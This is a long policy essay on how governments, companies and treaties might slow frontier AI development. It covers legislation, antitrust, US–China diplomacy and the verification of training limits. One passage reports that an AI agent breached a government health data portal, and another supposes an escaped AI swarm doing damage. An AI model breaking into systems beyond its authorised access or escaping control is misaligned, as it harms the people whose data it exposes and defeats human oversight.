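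Anthropic's own lobbying is a better reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the five principles. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only for imminent catastrophic harm, which contradicts the fifth principle. Another critic, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei has promised to make the principles one of his top priorities. Bullock sensibly suggests testing that promise by writing the bill the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

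### What Altman and Brockman proposed

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Like Amodei, they want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability thresholds. They would also limit how much smarter than people AI may become, which Amodei doesn't propose, and would raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it.

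They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed it as a common measure eight days earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company has published its own figures.

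The measure has serious weaknesses for this purpose. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while teaching its model to reason its way through a cyberattack. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. The essay recommends using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

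Under this proposal, the companies would apparently decide among themselves when a model could pass a threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly ask whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be. They call the final limit a question "that society must answer", but they don't give the government a role or explain who would enforce a decision or hear an appeal.

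OpenAI's proposal would therefore need antitrust protection more than Amodei's law would. An agreement among rival developers not to improve their models beyond a shared limit is just the kind that could violate the Sherman Act. Such a limit goes much further than the steps Altman was discussing in September when he said companies needn't wait for an exemption. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, those were steps like independent auditors and written safety arguments before big training runs.

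Congress could combine the two essays, taking the idea of a limit from OpenAI's and the enforcement from Amodei's, since Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. But by early December, OpenAI had not offered a draft law or an agreement for other companies to sign.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

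The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill's summary is broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some models already on sale arguably do that. If the broader wording became law, courts might have to decide whether Congress had banned products that millions of people use.

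The new department would monitor models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A defendant would get a trial, but the sponsors' summary doesn't describe a way to appeal the department's refusal to approve a model. As with Amodei's principles, the Administrative Procedure Act would probably apply unless Congress excluded it.

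If a president who opposed the law refused to staff the new department, it couldn't write the rules that would end the pause, and advanced development would remain illegal. He would do better to appoint a friendly secretary quickly and get lenient rules. The permanent ban would remain, but that secretary would also decide how strictly to enforce it.

The bill would replace a coordinated slowdown with a compulsory stop, leaving the companies little to agree on. Amodei opposes stopping because he thinks it is infeasible and undesirable. Trump opposes it more bluntly, telling the United Nations the day before the bill appeared that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

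The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. Sanders and Casar, who want Democrats to make it a top priority, will have to reintroduce it in January. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, argued in November that action "can't wait until 2027". Several current employees of AI companies support a ban. But the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate before it even faced a possible veto, and a few Democrats who dislike its criminal penalties could make that much harder.

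### AI chips in the defence bill

The defence bill Congress was negotiating in early December could affect AI sooner than any of these proposals. It might include the three bills Amodei endorsed on chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and chip sales to China, which thezvi identifies as the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. None of them would limit how fast an American company trains its models.

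The Business Times reported that negotiators had not decided whether to include them when Amodei published his essay. Nvidia has the most to lose, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year. Huang privately briefed two House committees on 1 December and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. OpenAI has also stopped supporting export controls, according to thezvi.

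The chip measures may make a slowdown easier to pass later, because members of Congress who fear losing to China could see that Washington was also holding China back. But Democrats won't yet control the Congress that finishes this bill. The separate proposal to let companies coordinate delays depends on the same negotiations, and Congress could easily drop that proposal and still pass the chip limits.

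### What the states can already do

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't give officials the power to block the release of a dangerous model. A company that hadn't finished its paperwork might delay a release by days, but probably not by months.

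New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule. Illinois's SB 315 is another such transparency measure, according to The Decoder.

Even the disclosures these laws require may be less informative than their supporters hoped. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy and, according to critics, weaker. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company can give the state one version and use another for its real decisions.

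States could go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general sue to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A similar law today would cover most of the industry, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Wiblin wants California to act until Congress does.

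A company could move its training to Texas, but it would still want Californian customers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raised most of the pigs in other states. The state could probably set similar conditions for selling a model. It would have more trouble regulating a model that a company trained in Texas and never sold.

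States can also slow the construction of data centres. According to Parekh, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in November in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Refusing a permit would limit a company's future computing power, but the company could keep training with the chips it already has.

### How a state could protect a slowdown

State attorneys general could sue over a pacing pact, but a state can also protect competitors from federal antitrust law.

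In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to raise prices, although more than 90% of the state's raisins were sold outside the state. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prevent a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. Later cases added that when private companies carry out the restriction, the state must have clearly adopted the policy and actively supervise them.

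California could use this doctrine to run a slowdown. It could pass a law calling for a common limit on frontier training, let the companies propose the details, and have state officials approve them and monitor the result. The companies would then have a defence against federal antitrust claims, including private suits. The state could not just declare a private pact legal and leave the companies to run it. Texas might still sue under its own antitrust law, and a court might object to California controlling a technology that the whole country uses.

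### What federal preemption would change

Trump tried to curb state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, but an order can't repeal them. The administration can sue a state or threaten to withhold its federal money, but it needs Congress to override state AI laws across the country. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Democrats could block another attempt next year.

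Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that followed the federal rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. The October draft that Bullock criticised would have given states less freedom.

A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier models would probably also end California's ability to supervise a slowdown, because the state could no longer adopt the necessary policy. Such a law would not normally affect general antitrust law, so unless Congress addressed that too, state attorneys general could still sue companies for agreeing to slow down, even though no state could order a slowdown.

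A state could hardly punish companies for obeying a federal waiting period, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Trump wants fewer state rules, so he might demand broad preemption in return for signing any such limit. Democrats would then have to decide whether a weak federal limit was worth giving up California's chance to write a strong one.

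## What heads of state and other governments would have to do

Even if Congress passed every part of Amodei's outline, the law would apply to a Chinese laboratory only when it did business in the United States, so DeepSeek could keep training models in China. The last step of Amodei's plan is therefore an agreement between governments, which American companies can help prepare but can't make.

### What companies can't do themselves

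Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google persuaded DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to join a pact to slow down. The Chinese signatures would mean little if Beijing wanted its companies to keep going, because no American judge could stop them and a Chinese judge probably wouldn't. The American companies would also struggle to check whether the Chinese ones had slowed down. They can't send engineers into a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's permission, which it would be very unlikely to give a private company if the army used the same site.

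The companies also have little to offer in return. China wants fewer American controls on advanced chips, and only the US government can relax them. An executive who tried to bargain over the controls in Beijing might break the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. However, no one has ever been convicted under it.

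A worldwide slowdown would need governments to:

- commit the whole country and make its developers comply
- admit foreign inspectors, or accept some other form of checking
- include their own military and intelligence laboratories, or openly exempt them
- use satellites and spies to look for cheating
- trade export controls, tariffs or other concessions for compliance
- decide when the other side has broken the agreement and how to respond

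Officials can do much of this work, but the trades usually need a president because they involve more than one department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks with China, while the Commerce Department controls chip exports, so only Trump can tell both departments what to offer. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent kept those controls out of the proposal he took to Chinese officials in September. In November, Bessent complained that Commerce was too slow to restrict certain chips.

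Companies and scientists can still make a deal easier to reach by designing common safety tests, agreeing on what an incident report should contain and working out how to check a training run without exposing trade secrets. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their governments were not bound by this, but diplomats can use it as a starting point for discussing recursive self-improvement.

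### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. China's commerce ministry counted these talks as the first dialogue on AI and placed them under the existing trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a three-day visit that ended on 25 September.

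The White House said afterwards that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but kept the words "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

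The channel was little more than an intention. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, on 19 November, the governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

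Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He expects these to include an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. But the White House Accord doesn't require incident reporting, so under the accord alone the US government might have nothing to pass on.

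It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had understood the White House's November date to refer to that meeting. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says the two sides had confirmed a separate round for the 27th. On the 24th, an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

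The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new claim. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The governments left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not any military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Joe Biden and Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. It isn't clear what would count as human involvement, since a commander might approve every strike or just the operation as a whole.

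None of this concerns the pace of AI development. The channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and the military understanding covers how armies use AI. The closest thing to pacing is Bessent's plan, in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Tests can delay a release, but sharing advice about them doesn't require anyone to delay one.

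Trump did not want more than this. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that he told journalists afterwards that "they" wanted to stop America's progress because it was so far ahead, and that the leaders hadn't spent much time on the subject. By "they" he may have meant his critics at home, but if he meant the Chinese, he had changed his mind about their position within days.

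Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than these limited results. That seems right for 2026, when both leaders were mainly trying to preserve a trade truce, but it may change if an escaped swarm does serious damage in both countries.

### China's position and the United Nations

Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States is, as he put it in November, "holding the line on export controls". This offer is unattractive to Beijing because if both countries slow down equally, China stays behind and still doesn't get the restricted chips. China would gain most from an American slowdown that it didn't have to join.

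Chinese officials responded to the September debate in general terms. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In Xinhua's account, he neither endorsed nor rejected Amodei's essay and did not mention the speed of AI development. Xi had also spoken in general terms at the White House, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

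This is compatible with both pacing and carrying on as before. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, is more specific. It suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is one scholar's opinion, but it overlaps with what Bessent said he wanted to discuss.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September. The Council is the one international body that could order every country to act, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Two months after the briefing, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen.

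### Why leaders also need a deal at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the groups at home that can accept or wreck the result, such as legislators, ministries, industries and the army. Putnam called the set of deals that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set". Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

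A rough guess at the win-sets for AI shows why the September summit produced a channel and nothing on pace:

| Possible deal | Acceptable in Washington? | Acceptable in Beijing? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, chip controls unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Equal waiting periods, chip controls unchanged | Perhaps, after a serious incident | Probably not |
| Equal waiting periods, chip controls relaxed | Probably not | Perhaps |

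Chips are the main difficulty. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced tighter controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had also just lost an ally on chip sales when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Few members of Congress would want to vote to relax controls after that.

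Leaders can enlarge a win-set by adding something else to the deal. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that Chinese purchases of American farm goods would help Trump at home after his party's losses in farming states. The purchases might also win over senators from those states who would otherwise oppose a deal on AI. But Trump can already get farm purchases without agreeing to slow AI, so adding them to the deal only helps if he already wants an AI agreement.

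Xi doesn't need an independent legislature's approval, which makes his promises easier to keep but can weaken his bargaining position. Putnam pointed out that a dictator can't credibly refuse a concession by blaming his parliament. Trump, by contrast, can say that the Senate would never let him ease chip controls, and Xi would probably believe him.

Putnam also distinguished a country that breaks a deal deliberately from one whose leader can't get it approved. China would have to worry about both, because even an American president who signed an agreement in good faith could fail to get it through Congress.

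### Treaty or executive agreement

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, the same share the Senate needs to override a veto. Unlike an ordinary law, a treaty doesn't need a vote in the House. But Congress can't negotiate one itself, so no majority in Congress, however large, can produce a treaty if the president refuses to negotiate.

An executive agreement is quicker than a treaty because the president can make it without the Senate, or with ordinary majorities in both chambers. That would be enough for the incident channel, but a limit on AI development would be harder to justify this way. Since 1961 American law has barred the government from limiting the country's armaments in a "militarily significant manner" unless the president makes a treaty or Congress authorises it. Opponents would say that a frontier model capable of cyberattacks counts as an armament,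 and by 2027 that may sound plausible.

An executive agreement also wouldn't automatically bind the companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president couldn't turn an international obligation into domestic law without Congress. If Trump promised Xi a 90-day wait between models, Meta could keep training until Congress passed a law or Trump found an existing power to enforce the wait. Xi could probably enforce it in China by having officials call the companies there.

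Whether the president seeks Senate approval matters less for how long the deal lasts. In 2018, Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, which Barack Obama had made without the Senate. The next year he withdrew from a nuclear treaty that the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5. China would therefore have reason to doubt a US promise with or without Senate approval.

### What Reagan and Gorbachev settled themselves

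That second agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, shows how leaders and officials can divide the work.

In Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in outline to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each on such missiles elsewhere. But Gorbachev insisted that Reagan confine his missile-defence programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they went home without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and in July he offered to give up the last 100 warheads as well. A Soviet diplomat in Geneva could not have made either concession on his own authority.

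Officials did most of the remaining work on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, negotiating which missiles it covered, how each side would destroy them and which sites inspectors could visit. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and by the middle of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The Americans had at first demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. They backed away from this once the Soviets seemed willing to accept, partly because American agencies and arms makers didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. In the end, up to 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched what came out of its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. Their role was similar to that of embedded evaluators, except that they worked for a rival government.

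Chip controls could block an agreement, as missile defence did at Reykjavik. Chinese and American officials can write an incident form or compare safety tests without settling the chip dispute. But if Xi makes looser controls a condition of any limit on the pace of AI development, only he can drop that condition and only Trump can accept it. The INF case is an encouraging example of what two leaders can do when both want a deal, but it offers little guidance for when one of them thinks he is winning.

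### What inspectors would have to check

AI models would be harder for inspectors to count than missiles, which are large objects, because a model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. The inspectors would check different things depending on what the two governments decided to limit.

A cap on computing power would be the easiest to verify. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can see the data centres. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same ones can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could test whether the records matched the snapshots. Governments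 would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train on a hidden stock. Smuggled chips would be a serious gap, and any fixed cap would gradually become too generous as training methods became more efficient.

Amodei's waiting period would be much harder to verify. An inspector would have to confirm that engineers had waited 60 or 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Chip counts wouldn't show this. The inspector would need the company's internal records and probably a desk in its offices, and could learn its best research ideas while there. Neither government would readily give the other's inspectors that access.

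Capability thresholds would also be difficult to verify. Anyone can test a publicly released model, but the models that matter most for self-improvement may stay inside the company. A first agreement with China might therefore have to rely on a cap on computing power, although Amodei prefers capability thresholds within the US.

The checks wouldn't need to be perfect. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated on missiles for Reagan, argued that verification is good enough if it catches a significant violation in time to respond. With an American lead of roughly four to ten months, a breach inspectors found after three weeks would do little harm, but one hidden for a year could use up the whole lead. Frequent checks would therefore matter more than catching every small violation, and a smaller lead would require more frequent checks.

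### China's power over its own developers

China could stop a worldwide slowdown by refusing to join. It couldn't directly prevent an American slowdown, but a US president who believed Chinese companies were about to take the lead would find it hard to continue one.

If Xi wanted a slowdown, he could impose one on Chinese companies more easily than Trump could on American ones. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. Officials can also act without a new law. In November 2020 they stopped what would have been the world's biggest share sale, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the country's financial regulators. A Chinese laboratory would probably postpone a training run if officials asked it to.

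The same power makes Chinese promises harder to trust. The government could order a laboratory to slow down publicly while continuing the work in a military data centre, and employees would have few safe ways to expose this. A foreign government can learn a lot about American AI from the newspapers. For example, AI employees openly called for pacing in the July letter, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

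China also can't recall the open-weight models its companies have already released. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using and modifying it after an agreement takes effect. A limit on new training would still matter because modifying an old model usually adds much less capability than training a better one, though it also takes much less computing power.

### What Europe could add, and what it could block

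The European Union can keep a dangerous model off its own market. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission examine the most capable general models and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw one. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer that wanted European customers might apply the same safety measures everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

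But the act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and used it only to build its successor, the EU would have little power over it. The EU could therefore add to an American slowdown by requiring more testing before release, but it couldn't by itself slow AI self-improvement in American laboratories.

The EU could, however, block a private pact between the companies. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely matches a coordinated slowdown. The ban applies to foreign companies if their agreement has a substantial effect in Europe, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An exemption from Congress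 or a Section 708 agreement would not protect the companies from EU law.

Article 101(3) offers a way out if the companies can prove that their agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
4. It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

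This is more generous than American law in that the Commission has counted benefits to society that an American court might refuse to consider. In 1999 it exempted an agreement in which manufacturers with about 95% of the European washing machine market promised to stop making their least efficient models. The Commission accepted that customers would save on electricity and that everyone would benefit from less pollution. The manufacturers still competed on price and in other ways.

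In 2021, by contrast, the Commission ruled against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which had discussed technology for cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by doing better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a cartel even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million but didn't fine Daimler, which had reported the others.

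A shared safety test looks more like the washing machine agreement, since it removes the worst products and leaves companies free to compete on better ones. A cap on training looks more like the diesel case because it restrains technical development. The companies could answer that the carmakers' agreement made the public less safe, while a training cap would make it safer. They would still have to show that no milder restriction would work and that European customers would share in the benefit. A low chance of avoiding a disaster has real value for those customers, but it is harder to measure than savings on an electricity bill. The companies could ask the Commission for informal guidance first, though its answer wouldn't bind a national court.

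### What Britain could do

Britain has the expertise to support a slowdown but not the power to cause or prevent one. Its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and it could help check an agreement or supply tests that neither Washington nor Beijing had written. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate part of one frontier company, but Google trains on computers in many countries and could move that work elsewhere.

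British ministers can remove the antitrust obstacle at home unusually quickly. Under the Competition Act 1998, they can exclude an agreement from the ban on anticompetitive deals if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate during the pandemic. It took days, whereas Section 708 took the American government months. An exclusion order would protect an AI pact only under British law, but it could set an example for other governments.

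### Countries that could profit by staying out

Some governments could weaken a slowdown by doing business with developers who wanted to avoid it. A country with cheap electricity and plenty of advanced chips could host training runs that were illegal in California. In November the United States began requiring licences for shipments of those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies out. American developers could still train models in those countries, so any American limit would have to apply to their training runs abroad.

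Washington would keep some influence over the host countries because it could refuse to let Nvidia sell them more chips. That influence would shrink if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

The Netherlands matters because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China and said the Netherlands should decide its own export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He and his Chinese counterpart also called for international rules on military AI. If the Dutch sold China more equipment during an American slowdown, ASML would earn more and China would eventually need fewer American chips. New chip factories take years to build, so these sales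 would do little to undermine a pause of a few months but could seriously weaken one of several years.

A limit that covered only the most capable models would also help smaller developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. That is harmless until they reach the limit themselves. Their governments would then have to apply it to them, or the most advanced AI development would move to countries like France and Canada.

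If the United States and China had already agreed on a limit, the Security Council could require every country to apply it to its own data centres. The Council did something similar in 2004, when it passed Resolution 1540, which ordered every country to adopt laws against terrorists obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Many governments were slow to carry out that resolution, and they would be slower still to carry out a new one if ignoring it brought them investment.

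## Whether the state is a fit check on a few AI executives

Governments can slow AI far more effectively than companies can, but that doesn't make them fit to control its pace. Critics of Amodei and Altman tend to show that a few executives shouldn't decide alone, then assume that officials would do better.

### The case for state control

The argument begins with how many people a slowdown would affect. If the leading companies delayed their models by a year, some patients might wait longer for new drugs, some workers might keep their jobs longer, and everyone's risk of disaster would change. Hardly any of these people would have a say in the delay, but they have no say in the race either. Executives already decide how fast AI develops, so the public's lack of a say is a reason for public control of the pace, whether fast or slow. Amodei accepts some of this argument, writing in September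 that "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not an AI executive, whom nobody elected. That power is valuable even if politicians know less about AI, because a country can correct a bad decision by replacing whoever made it. But elections are a slow remedy for dangers that Amodei expects within months.

The executives also profit from the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share offering. He argues that every step of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any step that gets in its way. This is a good reason not to let companies judge their own safety. It doesn't show that they would slow down too much, because they can also profit by going too fast. Karpf attributes the danger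 to the race for customers and investors.

The last premise is that only the state can bind a company that refuses to cooperate, as Meta did in September. This is the hardest premise to dispute, and Karpf applies it well to embedded evaluators, who would lack the legal right of access and the threat of fines that bank supervisors rely on. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approving Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

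Amodei prefers regulation to a voluntary pact, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him. Amodei and Karpf disagree more about who should write the rules than about whether to have any.

In Cohere's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez raises the same objection, asking why a few dominant companies should set both the safety standards and the speed of progress while competition law is relaxed for them. An antitrust exemption would make bad rules worse, because a rival who found a better way to build safe models could no longer count on the leaders to compete with it.

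Gomez's best example is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three firms that rate bonds, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and the companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. The three firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. This is a serious warning about evaluators hired by AI companies. But a government regulator created the barrier to new rating firms, so the example also counts against putting the state in charge.

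Gomez wants the public and government to lead, in consultation with industry. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reported that Gomez praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord, which relies on self-regulation.

The four premises are a strong case for letting someone accountable to the public make the final decision on the pace of AI development, but they provide little evidence about how well current officials would use that power.

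### Would a slowdown protect Anthropic and OpenAI?

Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little.

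The American Conservative applies this to pacing. Frontier companies spend enormous sums because each fears being overtaken, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less. That motive fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which, according to Karpf, had recently posted two profitable quarters in a row.

The magazine also compares embedded evaluators to the published prices that railway cartels once lobbied for, which let members catch anyone who secretly undercut them. The comparison is a good one, because evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to an agreed limit. But any real safety agreement needs that kind of checking too, so it can't tell us whether a pact is a cartel. The details of each measure are more informative:

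| Measure | Effect on Anthropic and OpenAI | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays alone | It loses revenue and part of its lead | All of them gain |
| The leaders cap their own training | They save money and keep their order, but can't pull further ahead | Those outside the pact can catch up |
| New models must wait before helping to build the next | They lose more if AI does more of their research | Those that use AI less lose less |
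| Every developer must pass expensive tests | They can afford it | Newcomers may have to give up |
| The US tightens controls on chips and distillation | They face less competition from cheap Chinese models | Chinese developers fall behind |

The last two measures would protect Anthropic and OpenAI most. A vague licensing system would also protect them, because large companies can hire lawyers and former officials to handle it. It would be odd for a cartel to want the waiting period, because Anthropic would give up more than a competitor whose engineers still write most of their own code. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A cap on computing power for AI research would likewise restrict the biggest spenders most, though Amodei prefers capability thresholds.

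Amodei answers the charge by citing Anthropic's record. He says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In November the company postponed training and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability in place, whereas an incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for relief from it.

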